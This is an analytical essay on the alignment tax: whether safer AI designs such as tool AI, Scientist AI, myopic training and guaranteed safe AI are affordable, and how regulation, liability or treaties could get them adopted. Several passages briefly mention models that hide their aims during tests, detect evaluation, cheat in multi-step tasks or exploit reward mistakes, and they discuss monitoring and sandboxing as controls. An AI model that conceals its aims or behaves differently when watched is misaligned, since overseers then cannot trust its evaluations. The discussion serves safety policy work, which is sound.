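The condition for narrow reward modelling looks unlikely to be met, since the leading companies have built general models and sell them for many kinds of work. A developer can still limit a general model for each job. Shah and colleagues suggest giving a coding agent read-only access to the internet and a short list of sites it can send data to. A human engineer does too many different things to work under these limits, but they might barely hinder an agent with one task. They restrict what the agent can do but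 do not change its knowledge or aims, so they give less protection than Hubinger's version.

### Two attempts to collect opinion

*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) considers whether seven techniques would fail to provide safety because developers are reluctant to accept the alignment tax.

| Technique | Would the cost prevent its use? | Reason given |
|---|---|---|
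| Training on human feedback | No | Companies want it anyway because it makes models more helpful |
| Training on AI feedback | No | Much the same as for human feedback |
| Training a strong model on a weaker supervisor's judgements | No | It uses ordinary fine-tuning |
| Adjusting internal representations of concepts such as honesty | No | It needs little training, with no sign of a large loss in performance |
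| Debate between models | Unclear | It takes many rounds and a human judge, though a reward model might replace the judge |
| Scientist AI | Yes | It will probably be much less capable for the foreseeable future |
| Iterated amplification | Yes | A person has to divide up every task |

The two researchers who made these judgements call their analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They don't rate tool AI, process-based supervision, myopic objectives or guaranteed safe AI, though they warn in a footnote that provably safe systems might go unused because they perform too poorly.

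Their judgment of Scientist AI contradicts Bengio's expectation that it would be at least as capable as an ordinary model. They give no measurements to support it, and they were assessing the proposal as it stood in early 2025. Bengio has since argued that the design can use the same kinds of network and most of the same training methods as current models, which weakens their reason for the judgment. LawZero's planned comparisons would be better evidence than either opinion.

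The review also gives a reason to adopt a technique that reduces competitiveness more than others. If ten protections each fail 10% of the time and their failures are independent, all ten fail together once in ten billion cases. If they always fail together, that happens in 10% of cases. Dung and Mai found that the first three techniques in the table share five of the six other weaknesses they considered, so adding a second or third may provide little extra safety. They judged that Scientist AI lacks four of those five and were unsure about the fifth, so it could be worth adopting even if it reduced competitiveness more than the others.

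But the review doesn't show that safer techniques always cost more. Its table lists two weaknesses for adjusting a model's internal representations, which the review treats as cheap, and two for iterated amplification, counting that technique's cost as one of them.

O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, surveyed a larger group. They invited 515 researchers to rate 105 areas of research, and 53 took part, each rating only the areas they knew. Participants rated from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) whether solving an area's main problems would greatly reduce the risk of severe harm, and whether $10 million over two years would bring significant progress.

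| Research area | Importance | Progress for $10 million | Ratings of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring of AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 9 |
| Changes to pretraining that make models easier to interpret | 4.00 | 3.80 | 5 |
| Debate | 4.10 | 3.50 | 10 |
| Verifiable designs, including guaranteed safe AI | 3.92 | 3.33 | 12 |
| Iterated amplification | 4.00 | 3.22 | 9 |
| Formal verification of AI systems | 3.82 | 3.09 | 11 |
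| Training on AI feedback | 3.10 | 2.80 | 10 |

The respondents thought the more ambitious designs were important but harder to advance than monitoring. But their ratings don't measure the alignment tax. They ranked training on AI feedback last for progress, although Dung and Mai consider it one of the cheapest techniques to use. It may have ranked last because an extra $10 million would add little to a method that already works. A design could also be cheap to study but expensive to run, as sparse models are.

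The samples are also very small, and the average for verifiable designs doesn't show how much the experts disagreed, which was more than in any other area of the survey. The standard deviation of their ratings for progress was about 1.7, on a scale where the largest possible standard deviation is about 2. For monitoring, it was below 0.7. Some experts evidently thought $10 million would achieve a great deal for guaranteed safe AI and related designs, while others thought it would achieve almost nothing.

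Neither study asked researchers whether they expected a company to adopt these designs given the likely loss of competitiveness. A claim that one of them is "widely judged uncompetitive" therefore rests on statements by individuals. Gwern argued against tool AI, and Byrnes wrote that the tax on an approval-trained agent could be infinite for very capable AI. Dickson and Hatfield-Dodds doubted that anyone could model the world well enough for guaranteed safe AI. Each view has prominent opponents: Drexler on tool AI, Shah on approval-trained agents and Dalrymple on guaranteed safe AI.

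Gao and colleagues are much firmer about models with most of their weights set to zero. They built such models and had good reason to hope the cost would be low, but they ruled out training a leading model this way.

### What developers use and what they leave out

Developers' choices are a second source of evidence. The table combines plans and safety reports published by Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic with the research described above.

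| Design | Position at the leading developers |
|---|---|
| Tool AI | They sell agents, but DeepMind's plan favours limiting them to well-defined tasks |
| Scientist AI | None has announced a system of this kind |
| Process-based supervision | OpenAI has studied it, but has not published how it trained its reasoning models |
| Myopic objective | DeepMind has tested it in experiments |
| Guaranteed safe AI | Anthropic and DeepMind prove properties of software, not of an AI's actions in the world |
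| Interpretability checks | Anthropic uses them in audits and OpenAI monitors activations, but neither is known to require a pass before release |
| Readable models | Written reasoning is in use, while sparse models remain a research tool |

DeepMind gives the fullest explanation of its reasons in its plan. Shah and colleagues think it plausible that powerful AI will arrive by 2030, so they want measures that a company could introduce at short notice and concentrate on methods that fit into current training. They still recommend investing in formal methods, but as a longer-term bet. This judgement is about the time-to-deployment tax, so it would hold even if a finished system with proofs cost nothing extra to run.

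Shah and colleagues cite lost performance as their reason for rejecting agents that deliberately stop short of finding the best plan. These agents are meant to be safer because extreme plans may be the most likely to exploit mistakes in the reward. A "satisficer" takes the first plan that is good enough, and a "quantilizer" picks at random from a top fraction, such as the best 10%. Suppose an agent considers 1,000 plans and only the top ten would work. A quantilizer choosing among the best 100 would succeed 10% of the time, whereas an agent that always took the best plan would succeed every time. Shah and colleagues expect the loss to be too large for the safety gained. They give no measurement, and the loss would be much smaller on tasks where many plans are nearly as good as the best.

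They view tool AI more favourably than Gwern does. They accept that requiring a person to issue every command slows work down, but write that this "arguably doesn't leave too much value on the table", because curing diseases or dealing with climate change requires expertise more than independence. They cite the self-driving car, which does all the driving while the passenger chooses the destination and can stop it at any time. But they also expect users to want more independent agents as reliability improves, so this restriction could become a greater disadvantage.

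They say that myopic training also lowers performance, though an overseer's approval might reduce the loss. Several of them helped to develop MONA, which combines the two, so they know the method well but may be inclined to favour it. They don't say this loss makes the method impractical, and they ask for more experiments on whether it can be made competitive.

The plan also contains parts of more demanding designs. It proposes formally proving that the software confining an AI has no flaws. That is far easier than proving that the AI's actions are safe, because the software is small and engineers can specify what it should do. For questions too hard for a person to judge, two copies of a model would point out flaws in each other's answers, a form of debate. Dung and Mai were unsure whether companies could afford debate, but DeepMind has made this kind of oversight central to its approach.

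OpenAI's recent safety measures are mostly added to a model trained in the usual way. It lists alignment training, sandboxes (sealed environments for running code), safeguards that block harmful output, and monitoring. It requires monitoring whenever models at least as capable as its Sol model use tools in reinforcement learning or evaluation, even though this takes considerable extra computing. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November 2026, adds outside assessors, including the interpretability company Goodfire.

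OpenAI is also moving some way towards a formal argument for safety. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any reinforcement learning run on a leading model. Ideally this would be a safety case, the kind of evidence-backed argument used in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls this an "aspirational north star" because new abilities make AI so hard to predict. A safety case can rest on tests and monitoring, so it is much less demanding than the proofs in guaranteed safe AI.

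Developers have thus accepted considerable expense for measures they can add to existing training, but have been much slower to adopt designs that replace it. A new training method that fails puts the whole model at risk, whereas a company can switch off a monitor that doesn't work.

### Why non-adoption is weak evidence of high cost

How much one can learn from a design's absence depends on how likely companies would be to adopt it if it were affordable. Suppose, with invented figures, that 30% of proposed designs are too expensive for any company to use. If companies would adopt only 10% of the affordable ones, because most are unfinished or little known, then the chance that an unused design is too expensive is

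0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.90) ≈ 0.32

This is hardly more than the original 30%. If companies would adopt 80% of the designs that are not too costly, the same calculation gives 0.30 / (0.30 + 0.70 × 0.20), or about 68%. A design's absence therefore suggests that it is too costly only if the design is ready to use and companies have seriously considered it.

Scientist AI fails the first of these tests. LawZero published the design's mathematical form only in July 2026 and has not yet demonstrated a working product, so companies have had nothing to adopt. Proofs about an AI's actions in the world are at a similar stage.

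Lack of awareness may also play a part. In *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* (2025), a survey of 111 AI experts, only 21% had heard of instrumental convergence, the idea that AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek the same things, such as power and resources. That idea is one of the main reasons for wanting AI without goals of its own. Safety researchers at the leading companies know it well, but they may have to convince colleagues who have never heard of it.

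A company may also turn down a design because it expects little benefit, even if the loss in competitiveness would be acceptable. Shah advised against using MONA in early 2025 partly because agents rarely cheated in ways that took several steps. Interpretability checks take little computing, but a developer has no reason to make release depend on them while a pass gives only weak assurance of safety. Better evidence of a benefit could by itself change the decision in both cases.

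A developer's decision not to use a design is most informative when the developer has tried it and explained why it stopped. DeepSeek tried process reward models and judged their benefit too small to justify the extra computing. However, that judgment applied to its own models and methods in January 2025, when capable reasoning models that could grade reasoning steps without special training were only just becoming available.

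## Could regulation or agreement get a costlier design adopted?

A rule that binds every serious competitor can make a less competitive design practical, because companies that follow the rule don't fall behind one another. But the main government schemes and international agreements of 2026 deal with testing, auditing and the pace of development, and none of them requires any of the seven designs.

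Paul Christiano's two responses to an alignment tax are to reduce it or to get it paid. According to the EA Forum's summary, researchers can reduce the tax by advancing the kinds of AI that are already easier to align, or by making existing kinds easier to align. The summary says that getting the tax paid can mean persuading individual companies to accept it or helping a group of them to coordinate. *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (Carlsmith, 2026) similarly separates progress in making AI safe from the ability to hold back its development when safety requires it. It adds a third factor, the ability to judge how large the risk is, which is needed to know when to hold back.

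An invented example shows why companies may avoid a tax that they would all prefer to pay. Two companies each earn $10 billion a year from AI. A safe design costs $1 billion a year, and a company that uses it alone loses another $5 billion to its rival. Each company that uses the baseline causes accidents that cost both companies $3 billion, because customers lose trust in AI generally. One company's yearly profit, in billions of dollars, is then:

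| | Rival uses the safe design | Rival uses the baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Company uses the safe design | 9 | 1 |
| Company uses the baseline | 12 | 4 |

The company earns $3 billion more with the baseline whatever the rival does. Both companies therefore choose the baseline and earn $4 billion each, although they would earn $9 billion each if both chose the safe design. Bengio told 80,000 Hours that AI companies and countries face this kind of problem, known as a prisoner's dilemma.

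Either of Christiano's responses could eliminate the baseline's advantage. Research could do it by halving both the cost of the safe design and the business it loses. A fine of more than $3 billion for using the baseline would also work, but the fine would need to be much larger if the rule were hard to check. If inspectors caught only one offender in four, it would have to exceed $12 billion.

### How much delay a lead can pay for

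When a safer design delays release, the size of a company's lead also matters. Suppose company A could release a new kind of model today, company B in three months, and company C, which is in another country, in nine. The table gives the months until each would release its model.

| Added delay | Who uses the safe design | A | B | C | First to release |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | A | 1 | 3 | 9 | A |
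| 5 months | A | 5 | 3 | 9 | B |
| 5 months | A and B | 5 | 8 | 9 | A |
| 10 months | A and B | 10 | 13 | 9 | C |
| 10 months | All three | 10 | 13 | 19 | A |

A can accept the one-month delay alone and still keep its lead. For a five-month delay, it needs a rule that also binds B, but the rule can leave out C, which is too far behind to benefit. With a ten-month delay, the arrangement fails unless C joins or something else slows it down. Even a one-month delay would use up A's lead after three models if it recurred with every new model and B never had the same delay.

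*Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Amodei called a six-week delay "very substantial" because the leading American AI companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic still chose to start pretraining its next models in January instead of November, although no incident had forced it to wait.

The postponement may set the company back by much less than six weeks. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that it will delay dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thinks this is slightly too low. The company's other research continues in the meantime. A rule that delays one stage of development may therefore set a company back less than the length of the delay suggests, but it also gains society less time.

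Even without a rule, companies can be persuaded to accept some competitive disadvantage for safety. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices had attracted them. After a few recruits have done so, he writes, the other companies become much more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates mention a practice only because they think Anthropic wants to hear it. The method suits practices that put a company at only a slight disadvantage, because better recruitment would hardly persuade one to accept the hundredfold rise in computing that comes with setting most of a model's weights to zero.

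### What inspectors would have to check

Governments have several ways to get a costlier design used, and each requires inspectors to check something different.

| Instrument | What inspectors check | Who chooses the design |
|---|---|---|
| Required design | How each developer trained and built its system | The government |
| Ban on a class of systems | That nobody is building or running one | The developer, outside the banned class |
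| Performance standard | How the finished system behaves | The developer |
| Waiting period | When training ended and how staff used the model afterwards | The developer |
| Public funding | How the recipient spends the money | The funder |

Some required designs would be harder to enforce than others. For guaranteed safe AI, inspectors could use a small program to recheck the proofs, but they would also have to judge the world model and the specification. To enforce a myopic objective, they would need the training code and records. A developer might break that rule by accident, since most supposedly process-based methods use final outcomes somewhere. With tool AI, inspectors would have to check customers as well as developers, because a customer can turn a tool into an agent by adding a short program that carries out its suggestions.

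A performance standard avoids these questions but requires a lot of testing. Suppose the law allowed at most one seriously harmful action in 10,000 tasks. To show with 95% confidence that it met the standard, a model would have to complete about 30,000 independent tasks without a seriously harmful action. The result would apply only if the model behaved the same way in ordinary use, and recent models can often detect when they are being tested.

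### Aguirre's ban on autonomous general AI

The proposal closest to requiring a particular design comes from *Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025), which argues for building powerful tool AI instead of autonomous, general-purpose AI that is smarter than people. According to the essay's website, the danger lies in the combination of high intelligence, generality and autonomy. The proposal would forbid systems that combine all three until their makers can guarantee that they are secure. A self-driving car would presumably remain legal, because it is autonomous but can do only one job.

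Aguirre would enforce the ban partly by tracking and limiting computing power, which is easier to observe than autonomy. A large training run needs many specialised chips and a lot of electricity, whereas the program that turns a tool into an agent can run on a laptop. According to the appendices to Keep The Future Human, an international agency would agree on limits with its member countries, which would give those limits legal force.

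The agency could lower the limits as algorithms improved. If the computing needed for a given result halved every year, the limit would have to fall to an eighth within three years to keep capability constant. The agency could also raise the limits if that became safe, perhaps once developers could offer provable guarantees. This would give the industry a reason to pay for research on guaranteed safe AI. But if the higher limit applied to everyone, companies would benefit equally whether or not they had contributed to the research.

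The proposal also includes strict liability, which would make developers of highly autonomous, general and capable systems pay for the harm they cause, even if they had been careful. Suppose such a system has a 1% chance each year of causing $50 billion of damage, and a safer design would reduce the chance to 0.1%. Expected damages would fall from $500 million a year to $50 million, so the developer would gain by adopting the design if it cost less than $450 million a year. But a company with only $10 billion could not pay more than that in damages, so the design would save it at most $90 million a year, and it might reject the design.

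Mowshowitz quotes Amodei as preferring liability based on fault. Companies would pay when they failed to take reasonable care, even if they had obeyed AI regulations. This gives a weaker incentive to adopt an unfamiliar design, because a company could argue that it was reasonable to take the same precautions as everyone else. Amodei and Mowshowitz agree that liability can't ensure safety without regulation.

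A ban would apply equally to all the companies that obeyed it, but it wouldn't remove the tax, because their customers would still lose the staff time that agents save.

### Bengio's coalition of states

Bengio proposes that governments pay for the safe design. In the 80,000 Hours interview, he described a coalition of countries that would develop advanced AI together, possibly with companies, under a treaty that lets members verify each other's conduct. The coalition would start with democracies and eventually include the rest of the world, and no single government would control the AI.

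Governments can justify extra spending on safety that a company can't, because many of the benefits go to people who aren't the company's customers. They could also share the expense. If a full-scale model cost $5 billion (an invented figure), ten governments splitting it equally would each pay $500 million. The Canadian and German funding for LawZero is a much smaller step in this direction.

Funding a safe system does not stop anyone else from building a dangerous one. Bengio hopes the coalition could overtake today's leaders with a different method. Countries with more reliable AI might use it more widely, and would have something to offer in negotiations with the great powers. This depends on whether the technical case for Scientist AI is right. If the design were less capable, the coalition would need its rivals to accept the treaty too.

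Wiblin objected that 10 or 20 governments might use the AI to dominate other countries or their own people, and that one member might seize control. He pointed out that companies at least have no armies. Bengio answered that the treaty would have to state its members' commitments clearly, and that sharing power among many governments would limit what a bad one could do, though he did not claim that this was guaranteed to work.

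### Amodei's waiting period

Amodei's plan would leave companies to choose their own designs. The November essay proposes a US federal law based on five principles: risk assessments, outside testing, independent evaluators inside the companies, a speed limit on using AI to improve AI, and pacing the most advanced development. In the passages Lifland quotes, the government could block the training, internal use or release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. A company with a much more capable new model would also have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using it to improve future models.

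The 60-day wait could reduce the extra delay that some safety measures cause. A four-week interpretability check, for example, would fit within the wait and not delay the company's research further. The check could still delay sales, because the wait applies only to using the model to build better AI.

Inspectors could easily tell when a model finished training, but only someone inside the company could see what staff did with it afterwards. The evaluators would therefore need roughly the same access as employees. Companies might also dispute which models count as much more capable, or divide one large improvement into several small ones. Assuming the wait applied to every small improvement, Lifland estimates that it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and AI that can do nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. Lifland describes both figures as highly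 uncertain.

Anthropic has adopted a wait of only 14 days, about a fifth as long as the one it wants a law to impose on everyone. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) attributes the difference to pressure from investors and the need to keep pace with rivals. Amodei says the period may grow.

*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) proposes combining speed limits of this kind with computing limits and safety standards that companies must meet before continuing. Limits on computing for research are easy to measure, but Leicht warns that companies could get round them fairly easily. For instance, a company could use its current model to write training data for the next one and record the work as customer service.

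### What governments and companies had agreed by the end of 2026

More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. They didn't ask for a particular design.

The US government already examines some models before release. An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give it access to leading models up to 30 days in advance. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on 1 July. An October analysis in the legal publication Lawfare called the result a licensing system in practice. The government could use this power to demand an interpretability check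 or a safer design. The Information reported in November that the administration had refused to release information about the framework, so outsiders can't tell what the government does demand.

In September, six AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which covers internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summarises its terms as self-policing, pressing ahead and projecting optimism. The accord is not legally binding, but Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reports that the White House was considering whether to make it so.

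The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November. Six countries and ten companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, promised to use outside testing "where appropriate" and to share alerts about serious incidents. The Next Web reported that the agreement sets no deadlines or common limits on risk, and that the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign. Even if the agreement required a costlier design, Google would be free to release first, like company B in the example above.

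On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, proposed a Manchester Compact for the UK's 2027 presidency of the G20. It would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Human oversight is the principle closest to one of the designs, tool AI, which leaves people to take the actions. But a government could just as well decide that a monitored agent was under enough human control.

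### Would the leading companies write rules for themselves?

Axios reported in December that David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, had called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture". Regulatory capture is when an industry shapes regulation to suit itself, often by putting new competitors at a disadvantage. For example, a rule that cost every developer $50 million a year would take 0.5% of a $10 billion budget but half of a $100 million one.

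In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous, but notes that Anthropic was ahead in that competition when Amodei asked everyone to slow down. He doubts that the industry should police itself.

A law could exempt small developers by applying only to the most capable models. Amodei also wants states to be free to pass stricter laws and companies to remain liable for harm, which a company hoping to use regulation to protect itself from competitors would be unlikely to request. Capture is a greater danger if the government requires a particular design, because the company that developed it would have a head start. That danger is a reason to let a public agency with its own experts make the decisions, which would answer much of Karpf's objection.

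### Rivals in other countries

Amodei accepts that a slowdown must not let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. According to Mowshowitz, Amodei argues that the United States is far enough ahead to take reasonable precautions and has other ways to slow China down. Amodei's September plan combined safety talks with China and continued chip export controls.

Lifland thinks this won't give researchers enough time, because he expects making superintelligent AI safe to take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. He therefore thinks an international agreement is probably necessary. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try to negotiate. If negotiations failed, he would resume development as slowly as possible without losing to China.

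The two positions assume different delays. A domestic law might be enough for a four-week inspection, as in the third row of the table above, but it would not be for a design that takes years longer than its baseline, such as a general assistant with proofs of safety, if anyone can build one.

An international agreement would also be harder to verify than a domestic law. Evaluators inside an American company could read its training code, but China and the United States would be reluctant to give each other's inspectors the same access. Chips and electricity use show roughly how much computing power a country has, but not whether a developer used a myopic objective. A treaty could therefore limit the scale of AI more easily than require a particular design.

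### Requiring a design before it has worked

Nobody has yet shown that Scientist AI, myopic training or proofs about an AI's actions in the world work at full scale. If a government required a design that later failed, every company would have accepted the added expense or lost performance for no benefit, and researchers might have neglected a better alternative.

A performance standard avoids this mistake by letting developers choose the design. But several of the designs are meant to prevent hidden aims, which a model could conceal during the tests, so a company could pass with a cheaper system that lacked the protection. For those designs, a government would need evidence about how the system works as well as how it behaves.

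Public money could pay for some of that evidence before any government makes a design compulsory. LawZero's planned comparison of small models, for example, would cost far less than training a full-scale one. A government could pay outside researchers to repeat it, and could also fund similar trials of myopic training on longer tasks.
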